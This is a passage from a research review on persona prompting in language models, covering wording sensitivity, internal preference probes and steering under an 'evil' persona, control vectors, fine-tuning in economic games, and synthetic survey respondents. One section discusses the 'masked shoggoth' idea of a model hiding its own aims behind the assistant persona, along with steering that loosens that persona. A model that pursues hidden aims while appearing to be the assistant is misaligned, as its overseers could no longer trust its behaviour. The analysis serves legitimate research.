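Borrowing gains from another model worked no better. The researchers tested all 42 possible transfers from one of seven model pairs to another. When they adjusted only the overall size of the borrowed pattern, it predicted worse than a single gain in 40 transfers, and significantly worse in 29. Using the data to also shrink the differences between the borrowed gains removed the significant losses, but the median improvement over a single gain was then only 0.0003 in Q².

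After rescaling, one trained model's persona effects predicted another's with a median score of 0.47. Models therefore share much of what they associate with each attribute, but a persona study on one model is still a poor substitute for measuring another.

### One statement or a full profile

A persona statement can also lose most of its effect when other text surrounds it. Zhou and colleagues inserted trait statements into long fictional profiles, or replaced a single field, and left the rest unchanged. In the base models, a trait kept only 2–10% of the effect it had on its own, and in the trained models with published figures it kept roughly 9–13%.

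If a trait on its own moves a choice from 50% to 73%, a tenth of that effect on the log odds would move the choice only to about 52.5%. This may help explain why single facts in Kayla's biography seemed to matter so little. The effect may shrink because the other facts compete with the trait, or because the model gives less weight to one line in a very long prompt, but this result does not establish either cause. The effects inside profiles were small enough for rounding errors in the computation to matter, so the exact percentages are uncertain.

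A test of short statements can't establish that the same traits will work in a biography. In the profiles, gains learned from short statements often did no better than a single gain, and sometimes did worse.

### A more responsive model may match people less well

Wording and training both change how strongly a model responds to personas. Using American survey questions and eight sets of models, Zhou and colleagues compared two ways of choosing which version to use. One was to choose the version whose answers changed most between personas, and the other was to choose the version that best matched people's answers on a set of practice questions.

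In six of the eight comparisons, the more responsive version matched people less well on new questions. The largest loss was 1.41 nats (units of natural log probability), in Qwen2.5, where the more responsive version gave people's answers about a quarter of the probability the other version did, on a geometric average. The more responsive version was always the one with assistant training, so responsiveness may not have caused the loss.

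Most of the loss came from overconfidence, which was also the problem with Llama 3.3 70B's survey answers. Dividing all of a version's log odds by one number, chosen using human data, cut the loss to at most 0.005 nats in every comparison. This division has the same effect as changing the temperature.

That correction can change the size of a difference between groups, but not its direction. If a model has older people agreeing with a statement more than younger people, they will still agree more after the correction. In a test with four demographic traits, the models got the direction right only 57–70% of the time, compared with about half for guessing. Two halves of the human sample agreed on the direction 95% of the time, so the differences were clear enough for a good simulation to find. A wording that increases the differences between personas may therefore increase some that are in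 the wrong direction.

### What a study with one template can establish

A template is the fixed text around the details that change from persona to persona. A study that uses only one template can show that a persona changes a model's answers under that template, and testing new questions can show that the result was not a fluke. But even thousands of runs with the same template can't show how much of the effect would remain with different wording.

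A simple formula shows why more runs don't help. Suppose the effect varies between reasonable wordings with a standard deviation of s, and e is the random noise in one comparison between two personas. With T wordings and n comparisons for each, the standard error of the average effect is

√[s² / T + e² / (T × n)]

Suppose a persona's effect varies between wordings with a standard deviation of 0.5, and a single comparison has a standard deviation of 2, both in log odds. Running 1,000 comparisons with one wording gives a standard error of about 0.50, nearly all of it from the choice of wording. Splitting the same 1,000 comparisons evenly across four wordings reduces it to about 0.26. A paper that uses only one wording can't estimate the variation between wordings, so its error bars usually leave out the larger source of uncertainty.

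Averaging results across wordings makes sense only if they give the model the same task. "You are a Hispanic woman" and "Act as a Hispanic woman" give it roughly the same task. But a prompt that asks what a Hispanic woman would say requests a prediction, and one that tells an adviser to maximize someone's points adds a goal. Averaging over such prompts would hide the differences readers most need to see, so the results for each wording should appear separately.

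In Zhou and colleagues' tests, the original effects predicted most of the reworded ones, so a large effect will often keep its direction when the persona is reworded. Its exact size is much less reliable, as the Qwen3 results show, and so is a claim that one attribute matters slightly more than another. The tests used small models and forced choices between two options, so larger models writing free text might be either more or less stable.

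Someone who changes the template after running a study may not have to start again. In all 12 settings that Zhou and colleagues tested, estimating each attribute's gain from scratch predicted worse than rescaling the old pattern when they used eight questions per attribute, but better when they used 64. Measuring all 57 attributes with 64 questions each took about 36,700 prompts for each pair of models. For a small pilot, it makes more sense to estimate one overall gain and remeasure only the attributes on which the study's conclusion depends.

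## Does a persona change the model's preferences internally, and do other methods change them more?

The experiments so far mostly show what models choose under a persona, but at least two internal processes could produce the same choice. Suppose a model playing a cruel villain chooses to write a threatening letter rather than a recipe. The persona may have changed the model's preferences, so that it now values writing the letter more. Or the model may still value writing the recipe more, as it would without a persona, and choose the letter only to comply with the prompt.

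Whether a persona changes a model's preferences or the model merely complies with it affects how far anyone can rely on the persona. A model that merely complies may return to its usual preferences in situations the instructions don't cover. That would fit Abels and colleagues' finding that personas tended to miss their targets in the direction of the model's default. But choices alone can't show whether the model's preferences have changed, because both accounts predict the threatening letter.

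### How to look for a preference inside a model

As a language model processes text, each of its layers computes a long list of numbers for every token. These numbers are called activations, and later layers use them to work out the next word. A linear probe is a formula that estimates some quantity from the activations:

estimate = w · x + b

Here x is the list of activations, w gives each of them a weight, and b is a constant. Researchers fit w and b on examples where they know the right answer, then test the formula on new ones. If it works, the activations contain the information, though the model may not use it. To check whether it does, researchers can add a multiple of w to the activations while the model is running, a method called steering. If the model's choices then change as expected, and adding a random vector of the same size has no such effect, w can influence what the model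 does.

Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, used both techniques on Gemma 3 27B and a Qwen model with 122 billion parameters. They repeatedly had each model choose which of two tasks to complete, from a pool of 6,000 that included maths problems, everyday chatbot requests and harmful requests. From these choices they calculated a utility for each task, which was higher for tasks the model chose more often. They then trained a probe to estimate the utilities from the activations at the end of the request. Neither stage used a persona, so the probe learned the preferences of the default assistant.

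On new tasks, the probe's estimates correlated with the actual utilities at 0.87 for Gemma and 0.94 for Qwen. When the training data left out the whole topic being tested, the correlations were still 0.83 and 0.87. A probe trained on a separate model that only encodes the content of a text did less well, so the main probe was probably picking up more than the subject of each task.

### What happens under an "evil" persona

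Gilg and colleagues tested a persona called Damien Kross, who enjoys other people's suffering and finds constructive tasks disgusting. They paired 500 harmful requests with harmless ones on the same topics, added a reply that fulfilled each request, and recorded the probe's score at the end of each reply. The table shows the average score in Gemma for harmful tasks minus the average for harmless ones.

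| | Default assistant | Evil persona |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on Gemma's activations | −4.52 | +1.15 |
| Probe on the text encoder | −3.23 | −1.01 |

Under the persona prompt, a probe trained on the assistant's valuation scored the harmless tasks lower, not higher. If Gemma had kept that valuation and merely complied with the prompt, the probe should have kept scoring those tasks higher. The order didn't reverse for the text encoder, which processed the same conversations, so the wording of the persona prompt doesn't easily explain the change.

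The reversal, however, appeared only in Gemma, and only at the end of the reply. The gap between harmful and harmless tasks shrank but kept its sign at the end of the user's request in Gemma and at both positions in Qwen. A persona with no preference for harm also shrank the gap, so a smaller gap alone is weak evidence that the model had adopted the villain's values.

Another reading of the reversal is that the probe may reflect whether a reply suits the character giving it, rather than whether the model values the task. A helpful reply is out of character for Damien Kross, just as a harmful one is for the assistant. The probe's response to true and false statements also fits this reading. In Gemma, it scored true statements 1.9 standard deviations higher than false ones, but 1.84 lower under a persona who lies compulsively.

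A second test used the evil persona's own choices. The probe's estimates had a correlation of +0.243 with the evil persona's utilities, even though those utilities had a correlation of −0.146 with the assistant's. A probe that captured only the assistant's preferences should have predicted the evil persona's choices slightly worse than chance. Gilg and colleagues then trained a probe on each of seven personas, including the default assistant, and tested it on the other six. In all 42 combinations, the probe did better than the similarity between the two personas' preferences would predict.

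The personas therefore seem to share part of the model's internal representation of preferences. The shared part may be small, since a correlation of 0.243 accounts for only about 6% of the variation in the villain's utilities. The average correlation over the 42 combinations was higher, about 0.44.

Steering had much larger effects. The researchers added the assistant's preference direction to the activations for one task's words and subtracted it from the activations for the other task's words. Reversing the signs raised the default assistant's probability of choosing the first task from about 1% to 99%. For the other six personas, the average rose from about 5% to 95%. A random direction of the same size had no effect.

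### Could the direction represent compliance?

When Gilg and colleagues strengthened their direction on the words of a harmless task, the villain persona chose that task. This is good evidence that steering doesn't simply boost obedience to the persona prompt, which should push the villain towards harmful tasks whichever task's words they steered. But steering might still make a task more prominent, or mark it as the one the prompt calls for. The researchers accept that they haven't ruled out every explanation of this kind.

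Prompts with conflicting preferences provide better evidence. For example, a persona might love maths but hate cheese, and the task might be a maths problem about cheese. The prompt doesn't specify how much each preference should count, so the model can't decide just by following instructions. Changes in the probe's scores still correlated at 0.88 with changes in the model's choices.

Another test used no persona prompt. Instead, it used 11 versions of Llama 3.1 8B that other researchers had trained to have particular characters, such as a sarcastic or a loving one. A probe from the original Llama predicted the preferences of all 11 versions better than the original's own preferences did, so obedience to a persona prompt can't explain the result.

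Other results conflict with this account or limit what the direction can explain. In a small pilot on Qwen, steering moved choices by only 6 percentage points, compared with 94 in Gemma, although the probe predicted Qwen's preferences very accurately. Removing the direction from Gemma's activations left 98–99% of its choices unchanged, so Gemma can evidently choose without it. When the researchers trained Qwen to be a sadist, the assistant's probe failed to predict the sadist's preferences (a correlation of −0.10). This might mean that training creates separate preferences while prompts reuse existing ones, but the main tests with prompted personas used Gemma, so the result could also reflect a difference between the two models.

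On balance, the results are evidence against the simplest compliance account, in which the assistant's valuation stays intact under every persona. They show less about economic choices, because the models chose between tasks rather than sums of money, and the main personas were preference endowments, with their likes and dislikes spelled out. The description of a villain who detests constructive work gives the model much more information about what to choose than Kayla's job and home town do.

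In one test that did use a biography, the researchers changed one of its ten sentences so that the person was, for example, either fascinated or bored by talks about AI. Out of 50 tasks, the one matching the changed sentence had the largest change in score in 36 of 40 comparisons for Gemma and 26 of 28 for Qwen. One line in a biography can therefore change how a model represents an option, at least when the line states an interest in exactly that option.

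### An actor, or a change of character?

*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) describes two pictures of language models that resemble these two accounts. In the paper's own model, a language model learns to simulate many characters from its training text, and later training selects and refines one of them, the helpful assistant. On this view the assistant is itself a persona, and a persona prompt either replaces it with another character or has it play a part.

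They leave open whether the language model has aims of its own, apart from those of the characters it simulates. In the "operating system" picture it has none, so the only preferences are those of the current character. In the "masked shoggoth" picture, named after a monster from horror fiction, it does have its own aims and plays the assistant to serve them. The second picture is an extreme form of the compliance account.

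Gilg and colleagues looked for signs of a fixed set of preferences beneath all the personas. They removed from the probes' predictions whatever the preferences of the two personas involved could explain. What remained resembled the assistant's preferences, but it resembled the mathematician's slightly more and those of two other personas about as much. This is evidence against the idea that the assistant's preferences underlie every persona. It doesn't rule out a "shoggoth", an underlying character whose preferences needn't resemble the assistant's.

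Marks and colleagues cite evidence that models reuse the same internal features for different characters. For example, strengthening features that are active when people in the training text are sycophantic or sarcastic makes the assistant behave the same way. This is consistent with the shared preference direction in Gemma, but it isn't evidence for one picture over the other, because both allow a model to reuse features. Marks and colleagues are also unsure how complete their account is.

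A model can also adopt a persona only partly. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) had three open models answer 240 questions in each of 275 roles, from consultant to ghost, and averaged the activations for each role. These averages differed mainly along one dimension, with fantastical characters at one end and roles such as evaluator and reviewer at the other. The default assistant was very close to the evaluator end. The researchers defined the assistant axis as the default assistant's average activation minus the average across the roles that a model had fully adopted.

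When prompted to play a role close to the assistant, such as a lawyer, the models typically offered legal help but still called themselves language models. Steering them away from the assistant made them more likely to take on the role completely, and steering them further often made their style mystical or theatrical. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues conclude that training only "loosely tethers" a model to its assistant persona.

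If models adopt a persona only partly, that could help explain why biographies barely changed how most of them divided money. A model given Kayla's biography may remain an assistant speaking in her voice, adopting her manner but keeping its own habit of splitting evenly, as Mistral Small seemed to do when it played the accountant Kathleen. But Lu, Gallagher and colleagues judged the roles by what the models said about themselves, so it isn't clear that fully adopting a persona would change a model's economic choices. Repeating the dictator game while steering models away from the assistant persona would test this.

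### Steering the dictator game with control vectors

Cook and colleagues tried steering after the 60 biographies had largely failed. They wrote pairs of prompts that were identical except for a few words. One version began "You are a rationally optimizing agent" and the other "You are a fair and equitable agent", and both continued with the currency trade they had used for task masking. Subtracting the activations for the second prompt from those for the first cancels much of what the prompts have in common. Many pairs with different wordings make the result less dependent on any one phrase. The remaining difference, Δ, is the control vector, and the researchers added it to the activations during a run:

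steered activations = original activations + s × Δ

The number s sets the strength. A positive value pushes the model towards self-interest and a negative one towards fairness.

In the plain dictator game, positive steering strengths tended to move offers towards zero and negative ones towards half. The vector had this effect even though the researchers had built it from the currency trade story, which suggests that it captured more than the details of that story. Gemma 3, which offered nothing by default, moved towards an equal split only at extreme strengths. Shifts were slight where the currency story had already made the models selfish. Cook and colleagues graph the offers at each strength but don't report average effects, so it is hard to say how much more the vector changes offers than personas do.

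The comparison also favours the control vector, which was derived from prompts that state a goal, while the biographies state none. A fairer test would compare the vector with a prompt that includes the sentence "You are a rationally optimizing agent". Horton and colleagues found that such a sentence was nearly always enough in simple dictator games with larger models. Vectors may be more useful for models that respond poorly to stated goals, such as OLMo 2 and Phi-4, since the vector shifted both models' offers.

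### Why steering worked less well in the job search

The same researchers had much less success with patience. Their job-search task, in which an unemployed worker accepts a permanent wage or waits for a better one, also includes a small chance each day that the worker dies. A discount factor β measures patience. If β is 0.8, a dollar tomorrow is worth 80 cents today. With a daily benefit of b, the worker should accept a wage w if

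w / (1 − β) ≥ b + β × (expected value of tomorrow's choice)

Suppose the benefit is $100, each daily offer is equally likely to be $120 or $200, and there is no chance of death. Accepting $120 has a total value of 120 / (1 − β), and holding out for $200 has a total value of 100 / [(1 − β)(1 − β/2)]. These are equal when β is one third, so a worker who takes the $120 has a β of at most one third, and one who waits has a β of at least one third.

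This calculation only makes sense if the model accepts wages above some threshold and rejects those below it. Gemma 3 nearly always did so, while Mistral v0.3 accepted almost any wage. Nearly all the models sometimes accepted a wage lower than the benefit they would give up. Where Cook and colleagues could estimate β, the average was mostly between 0.2 and 0.8. Even the top of that range implies extreme impatience, since a daily β of 0.8 makes a dollar next week worth only 21 cents now.

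The estimates also changed with the situation. For most models, the standard deviation of β across experiments was 0.2 to 0.3. Reframing the job search as an asset sale raised β for some models and lowered it for others. In the dictator game, however, the size of the pot barely affected offers.

The researchers built one control vector for patience and another for risk tolerance, because waiting for a better wage also means risking death. Neither vector was clearly better. The risk vector moved Phi-4's β across a wide range, up to about 0.85, but had no effect on Gemma 3 at any strength. Personas also had little effect in this task.

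Cook and colleagues suspect that the complexity of the problem is part of the reason, and that models may represent some preferences too diffusely for one vector to capture. Another possibility is that some models have no stable level of patience to adjust. A vector for patience can shift a choice consistently only if patience affects that choice consistently. But this would not explain Gemma 3's resistance very well, because its choices were among the most orderly.

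### Training a preference into the weights

Fine-tuning changes the model itself by continuing its training on new examples. Lu, Dhanda and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o in *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences*. Before fine-tuning, in a prisoner's dilemma where one player moves first, the model cooperated as the first player 97% of the time, compared with 30% for human participants, and it hardly reacted to changes in the payoffs.

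The researchers first tried prompts that described the agent as self-interested or as partly moral, and cooperation remained high under both. They conclude that prompts change surface behaviour without giving the model the underlying decision rule. However, the model could reply with at most 20 characters, too few to work out the best choice. OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, which reason before they answer, were almost perfectly self-interested in the same games without any fine-tuning. The answer format may therefore explain part of the prompts' apparent weakness.

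The fine-tuned versions each learned from 400 worked examples of the prisoner's dilemma. In one set, the player maximizes its own expected payoff. In the other, half the weight goes to a universalizing concern, which asks how the player would do if everyone adopted the same strategy:

value = ½ × (payoff against the expected opponent) + ½ × (payoff if the opponent plays the same strategy)

Suppose two players each get 75 if both cooperate and 30 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 90 and the other gets 10. At the human cooperation rates the researchers assumed, always defecting earns 43.2 on average, and cooperating unless the other player has already defected earns 36.5, so a self-interested player defects. But if both players use the same strategy, defecting earns 30 and cooperating earns 75. The universalizing player averages the two results for each strategy, which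 gives 36.6 for defecting and 55.8 for cooperating, and therefore cooperates.

Lu, Dhanda and colleagues then estimated each model's preferences from its choices in the prisoner's dilemma, an ultimatum game and a trust game. In the trust game, one player can invest money and the other decides whether to return some of it. The target values are the preference weights used to generate the training examples.

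| Weight on | Original GPT-4o | Self-interested: target | Self-interested: result | Universalizing: target | Universalizing: result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dislike of being behind | 0.04 | 0 | −0.03 | 0 | −0.01 |
| Dislike of being ahead | 0.61 | 0 | 0.22 | 0 | 0.44 |
| Universalizing concern | 0.05 | 0 | 0.17 | 0.5 | 0.41 |

Training moved most of the weights towards their targets, but the self-interested model became more universalizing instead of less. The researchers note that the universalizing weight is hard to estimate when a model expects others to act as it does.

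The model's choices show clearer mistakes. The self-interested model always cooperated when it moved first. In the game with payoffs of 90, 45, 15 and 10, it did so even though its stated beliefs implied an average payoff of about 50 for defecting and 28 for cooperating. Lu, Dhanda and colleagues suggest that it learned to do this from its training examples, many of which had cooperation as the best first move. The training also carried over imperfectly to other games. The self-interested model returned money in 55% of trust games, although it would always have earned more by keeping it. In one ultimatum game, it always rejected an offer of 15 points and received 10 instead.

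The two fine-tuned models also behaved differently in a simulated market with two competing sellers. Under a prompt that encouraged competition, the self-interested model set the competitive price and the universalizing model charged well below it. Under a prompt that implicitly encouraged collusion, both charged more than the competitive price, though less than the original GPT-4o. Fine-tuning changed the models' default behaviour and reduced, but did not remove, the prompt's influence.

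### Training a model to follow its personas

Liu and colleagues tried to train small models to gamble in line with the risk attitudes they assigned to personas. The models had labeled some personas risk-loving and others risk-averse, but they gambled in much the same way whichever persona they adopted. For each of the 400 biographies, the researchers paired a statement about risk that fitted the model's own label with one that didn't, and trained the model with direct preference optimization to favour the first.

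They tested the result on new personas who sought or avoided risk with gains, losses or both. Before training, Llama 3 8B gave losses a weight of 0.42 as a persona who loved risk and 0.32 as one who always avoided it, though the cautious persona should have weighed losses more. After training, the weights were 0.16 and 0.55, which is the correct order. But even the cautious persona still counted a loss less heavily than an equal gain, since its weight was below 1. The parameter for gains hardly changed in either model.

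This training makes the model adhere more closely to what it infers from a biography, and the inference may be wrong. Llama had labeled nearly all the women risk-averse, so the training could cause that stereotype to influence choices that it hadn't affected before. Scores on a broad test of academic knowledge stayed the same, but such a test wouldn't reveal this problem.

### Cost, access, precision and side effects

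These studies used different models and tasks, so they don't support a ranking of the methods by strength, but they show what each method requires and how it tends to fail.

| Method | Access needed | Preparation | Control over strength | Main side effects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persona prompt | Any model | A sentence or a biography | Only through the wording | Can change unrelated choices |
| Control vector | The model's weights | Paired prompts and tests of different strengths | A number, but with no fixed relation to the size of the effect | Strange or incoherent text at high strengths |
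| Fine-tuning | The weights or the developer's training service | Hundreds of examples and a training run | Numerical targets, met only roughly | Habits copied from the examples, present in every conversation |

A persona prompt is the easiest method to try and to remove, and for a simple goal it may be as effective as any other. A developer who uses a closed model through its ordinary interface can't add a control vector.

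With an open model, a control vector allows finer adjustment than changing a word in a prompt, but researchers have to find the right strength by testing, and the usable range can be narrow. Gemma's text became less coherent once Gilg and colleagues added a vector larger than about 6% of the typical activation size. Cook and colleagues also doubt that one set of paired prompts will produce a good vector for every model.

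Fine-tuning makes the most sense when an agent needs the same preferences in every conversation and there is time to test it on tasks outside the training data. Its side effects aren't always harmful. Lu, Dhanda and colleagues report that their training improved scores for social bias and resistance to misuse and left factual accuracy about the same. But the model that always cooperated first had learned from examples with correct calculations, so an agent's choices need checking even when its training examples are correct.

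## Do models with personas answer like the people described?

A model can follow a persona closely and still poorly predict how the people it describes would answer. Checking this requires human data and a benchmark, because an average error of eight percentage points is hard to judge without knowing how well a researcher could have predicted the answers without the persona.

### The survey average as a benchmark

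Suppose 64% of graduates and 56% of everyone else support a policy, and the two groups are the same size, so overall support is 60%. A researcher who knows only the overall figure can use 60% for both groups and will be off by 4 points each time. A model given personas from each group might instead produce 75% for graduates and 45% for everyone else. Those estimates have the right average and correctly show more support among graduates, but each is off by 11 points. The personas reflect a real difference between the groups but exaggerate it so much that the estimates are worse than using 60% for both.

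A model can also be less accurate than the average without exaggerating the gap. If the true figures are 64% and 56% and the model produces 74% and 66%, it gets the 8-point gap right, but both figures are 10 points too high.

In *When LLMs Speak for Groups*, Ratto (2026) applied this benchmark to three leading models. The personas described groups by sex, age, education, race or ethnicity, income or employment. The human answers came from ten high-quality surveys of the United States and Canada, on topics from health and crime to technology and values. The models' answers were less accurate than the survey average would have been. They were least accurate for racial and ethnic minorities and for people with less education, lower incomes or no job.

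The errors would also be hard to correct. Depending on the topic, the models exaggerated the differences between groups or shrank them, and they rarely identified which groups differed most. On some questions about lived experience, such as access to services, they erased differences that the surveys had found. Two models sometimes misrepresented the same group in different ways on the same question, so switching models could change a researcher's finding about that group.

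Anyone who already had the survey average would have done better to use it and ignore these personas. Personas could still be useful to someone who has no survey.

Bang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *What Is a Simulated Respondent Worth?*, put the same comparison in units of people. A source of estimates is worth r respondents if its average squared error equals that of r people drawn at random:

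r = V / G

V is the variance of one person's answer and G is the source's squared error, both summed over the possible answers and averaged over the questions. If people split 60% to 40%, V is 0.6 × 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.48. A model that is 10 percentage points off on both answers has a squared error of 0.1² + 0.1² = 0.02, so on questions like this one it is as accurate as 0.48 / 0.02 = 24 respondents.

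Bang and colleagues tested recent models on 246 questions from weekly American polls conducted in October and November 2026, after the models' training had ended. They scored the models' estimates for twenty groups, defined by demographics, party, ideology or past vote. Using the overall poll result as the estimate for every group was as accurate as polling 15 members of the group. Eleven GPT and Claude models that weren't shown the overall result were as accurate as polling between 6 and 27 members, so only the better models beat it. For broad groups such as men and women, whose answers are close to the overall result, using that result was as accurate as polling 179 members, compared with 34 for the best model.

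These models perhaps had an easier task than Ratto's, because they estimated what percentage of a group would choose each answer instead of playing its members. When Bang and colleagues had models simulate a panel of sixteen personas, the panel did not consistently beat the direct estimate. Role-play may therefore be unnecessary for someone who only wants to know what a group thinks.

### Stereotyping and lost variety

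In May 2026 the Pew Research Center summarized earlier studies, which had found that AI respondents tended to stereotype groups, represent Republican views less well than Democratic ones, and understate how much people disagree. Pew published its own test that September. *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?* (Smith and colleagues, 2026) compared high-quality polls like Pew's with synthetic surveys of "digital twins", personas built from profiles of real people. The twins estimated public opinion poorly, with especially large errors for some groups, including Republicans and Black adults. *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion* (2026), a chapter of the same study, reports that the synthetic respondents exaggerated differences between demographic groups and made some answers look nearly universal.

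The two main errors in this literature are stereotyping, which exaggerates the differences between groups, and loss of variety, which understates the differences within them. The example of the pensioner and the nurse showed that a correct average can hide both errors. A correct total variation can also hide them, as in this invented case of two groups of equal size answering a yes-or-no question.

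| | People | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Group A answering yes | 60% | 100% |
| Group B answering yes | 40% | 0% |
| Overall | 50% | 50% |
| Variation explained by group | 4% | 100% |

Half of the people and half of the model's personas say yes, so the total variation matches too. But group membership predicts people's answers only weakly, while it predicts the personas' answers perfectly. A company that used the model to decide whom to advertise to would wrongly conclude that the two groups are separate markets.

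Both errors can arise when the experimenter records only the model's most likely answer for each persona. If the model correctly estimates that 60% of group A would say yes, every member of group A says yes unless something else in the profile pushes the probability below one half. Sampling answers at temperature 1 would avoid this if the model's probabilities were right, but some chat models put nearly all the probability on one answer, as Llama 3.3 70B did in the Mannheim team's survey test. These problems may also explain why asking for percentages works at least as well as role-play. *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (2026) cites earlier evidence that models describe the spread of opinion in a group better than they simulate it.

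Errors for subgroups can be much larger than the error for the whole sample. Verasight, a company that sells surveys of real people and so has an interest in the outcome, compared its own respondents with digital twins of them. According to Verasight's *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?*, the twins' overall approval of Donald Trump was off by about four points. Their estimates of opinion among Black and Hispanic respondents were off by about 15 points on average, and errors for small subgroups reached 30 points. Noise in the human data may explain part of the largest errors, since a small subgroup contains few real respondents, but it is a less likely explanation for the 15-point average.

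### Why a more responsive model can be less accurate

Models tend to treat every detail in a persona as if it mattered. *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026) changed one demographic detail at a time and found that models responded to every detail they received, producing effects that the human data did not support.

A formula shows when responding to personas does more harm than good. Suppose a model gets the overall result right, and define a group's gap as the difference between the group and that result. Let s be the typical size of the model's gaps divided by the typical size of the real ones, and let c be the correlation between the model's gaps and the real ones (calculated without subtracting their averages). Then

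model's squared error / survey average's squared error = 1 + s² − 2sc

A ratio below 1 means that the model beats the survey average, which happens only when s is less than 2c.

| Size of the model's gaps (s) | Ratio if c = 0.3 | Ratio if c = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (no response to the persona) | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.3 | 0.91 | 0.61 |
| 0.8 | 1.16 | 0.36 |
| 1 (gaps of realistic size) | 1.40 | 0.40 |
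| 2 | 3.80 | 1.80 |

The error is smallest when s equals c. If a model has only a rough idea of which groups differ, its gaps between groups should therefore be smaller than the real ones. Making them as large as the real ones would produce more error than ignoring the personas. Greater responsiveness improves fidelity only until s reaches c, unless whatever increases it also improves the model's knowledge of the groups.

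This fits the evidence reasonably well. Ratto's models rarely reproduced which groups differed most, suggesting a low c, and they were less accurate than the survey average. The models that Zhou and colleagues tested often got even the direction of group differences wrong, and the more responsive versions mostly matched people less well.

### Personas with measured traits

If models know too little about how demographic groups behave, an experimenter can tell them how particular people behave. *Bias-Adjusted LLM Agents for Human-Like Decision-Making via Behavioral Economics* (Kitadai, Fukasawa and Nishino, 2025) took this approach with the ultimatum game. Its personas came from Econographics, a survey that used real payments to measure 21 behavioural indicators in 1,000 Americans. The indicators include altruism, trust, patience, several attitudes to risk, and dislike of having more or less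 than others. Each of 1,000 agents received one participant's measurements, plus age, gender, country and a score on a test of reflective thinking. A shorter version used 6 of the indicators.

The proposer divided 100 coins, each worth 10 cents. Kitadai and colleagues measured the Wasserstein distance between how the agents played and how people played in an earlier experiment, so a lower figure means a closer match. The figures below are in hundredths and are comparable only within a column.

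| Model | Traits in the persona | Distance for offers | Distance for acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | None | 1.13 | 0.289 |
| | 6 | 0.961 | 0.137 |
| | 21 | 0.923 | 0.090 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | None | 1.25 | 0.332 |
| | 6 | 1.08 | 0.213 |
| | 21 | 1.09 | 0.141 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | None | 1.49 | 0.227 |
| | 6 | 1.00 | 0.082 |
| | 21 | 1.15 | 0.172 |

The traits helped responders most. Without them, all three models accepted nearly every offer above 20 coins, whereas people become gradually more willing to accept as the offer rises. With traits, the agents refused more of the low offers, and the best version of each model cut the distance by 58% to 69%. For proposers, the best versions cut it by 14% to 33%. Gemini offered 40 coins almost every time without a persona and mostly 50 with traits, so its offers changed but did not become much more varied.

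Kitadai and colleagues suggest that a responder's choice follows fairly directly from traits such as dislike of inequality, while a proposer also has to predict what someone else will accept. The traits resemble preference endowments, except that their strengths come from real measurements. More traits did not always help, since Gemini did better with 6 than with 21. The researchers suggest that it took the longer list too literally and refused too often, which would be another case of too much responsiveness.

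The comparison with agents given no traits makes the personas look better than it should, however, because all the agents ran at temperature zero, where a thousand proposers without personas could hardly have varied. Almost any set of differing personas would have added some variety. A control group of agents with invented traits would have shown whether the real measurements mattered. The people in Econographics also weren't the people who played the game, so the study can't show whether an agent with someone's traits plays as that person would.

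### Predicting what one person will pay

Choi, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Pay What LLM Wants*, could make that comparison because they had personas and choices from the same people. The 522 respondents, all Koreans in their thirties, answered 65 questions about their background, education, cultural tastes and knowledge of the arts. In hypothetical scenarios involving a music performance and an art exhibition, they then said whether they would attend at the regular price, whether they would attend if they could name their own price, and if so, how much they would pay.

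GPT-4o, Llama 3.2 90B and Qwen2.5-VL 72B received each person's 65 answers in Korean and then answered the same questions, at temperature zero. In one condition, each model continued from its own earlier answers. In the other, the experimenters replaced those with the person's real answers before asking the next question. The table shows how often the models' answers matched the person's in this second, easier condition.

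| | GPT-4o | Llama 3.2 | Qwen2.5-VL | Always "yes" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Would attend the concert at own price | 70.5% | 80.8% | 76.8% | 78.4% |
| Would attend the exhibition at own price | 76.4% | 73.4% | 65.7% | 62.6% |
| Exact payment, concert | 15.7% | 26.4% | 33.7% | |
| Exact payment, exhibition | 28.4% | 23.2% | 24.2% | |
| Every answer right | 4.0% | 1.0% | 4.4% | |

The last column isn't in the paper. The paper's percentages imply that 409 participants were willing to attend the concert and 327 the exhibition, so a program that always answered yes would have been right about that many people. For the concert, two of the three models did worse than this program despite being given 65 facts about each person, and Llama beat it by only 2.5 percentage points. The models did better on the exhibition, where the participants' real earlier answers may have helped.

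The figures for getting every answer right make the models seem less accurate than they were. Someone who was right 60% of the time on six unrelated questions would get all six right only 4.7% of the time, and a guess at a payment counted as wrong even if it was only slightly off. The models' payments also clustered at a few prices, while people's varied much more.

Choi and colleagues report that the models did reasonably well on group patterns. They used regressions to estimate how each trait affected choices, for both people and models, and compared the results. When the models weren't given people's real earlier answers, the direction of the effects matched in 55% to 66% of cases, not far above the 50% expected from guessing. With those answers, it matched in 72% to 86%.

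Another of their measures made the models look better. It counts the share of traits that are statistically significant for both people and the model, or for neither. Suppose only 3 of 30 traits are significant for people and none are for the model. The two agree on 27 traits, or 90%, though the model has missed all 3 that are significant for people. Llama came close to this in the harder condition, where agreement was 83% but no trait was significant for both people and the model.

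The study offers little evidence that a fuller description improves predictions. Rewriting the 65 answers as a life story lowered GPT-4o's share of completely correct predictions from 4.0% to 0.2%, and Qwen's from 4.4% to 1.3%. Asking GPT-4o to reason step by step, or showing it examples from similar people, also lowered its share. But every version contained essentially the same facts, and the study didn't test any model without a persona, so the results don't show how much the 65 answers contributed.

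### Digital twins

The most detailed personas, called digital twins, use hundreds of answers from one person. Gupta (2026), in *AI agents not ready to replace humans in behavioral research*, reported in September that these twins don't yet replicate the views of the people they are based on. Peng, Gui and colleagues reached the same conclusion in *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025). They built twins from people's answers to more than 500 questions and compared the twins with those people in 19 studies with 164 outcomes. The average correlation between people's answers and their twins' was about 0.2, so the twins accounted for roughly 4% of the differences between people. Among other distortions, the twins' answers were stereotyped, varied too little from one twin to another, and were more rational than the real people's.

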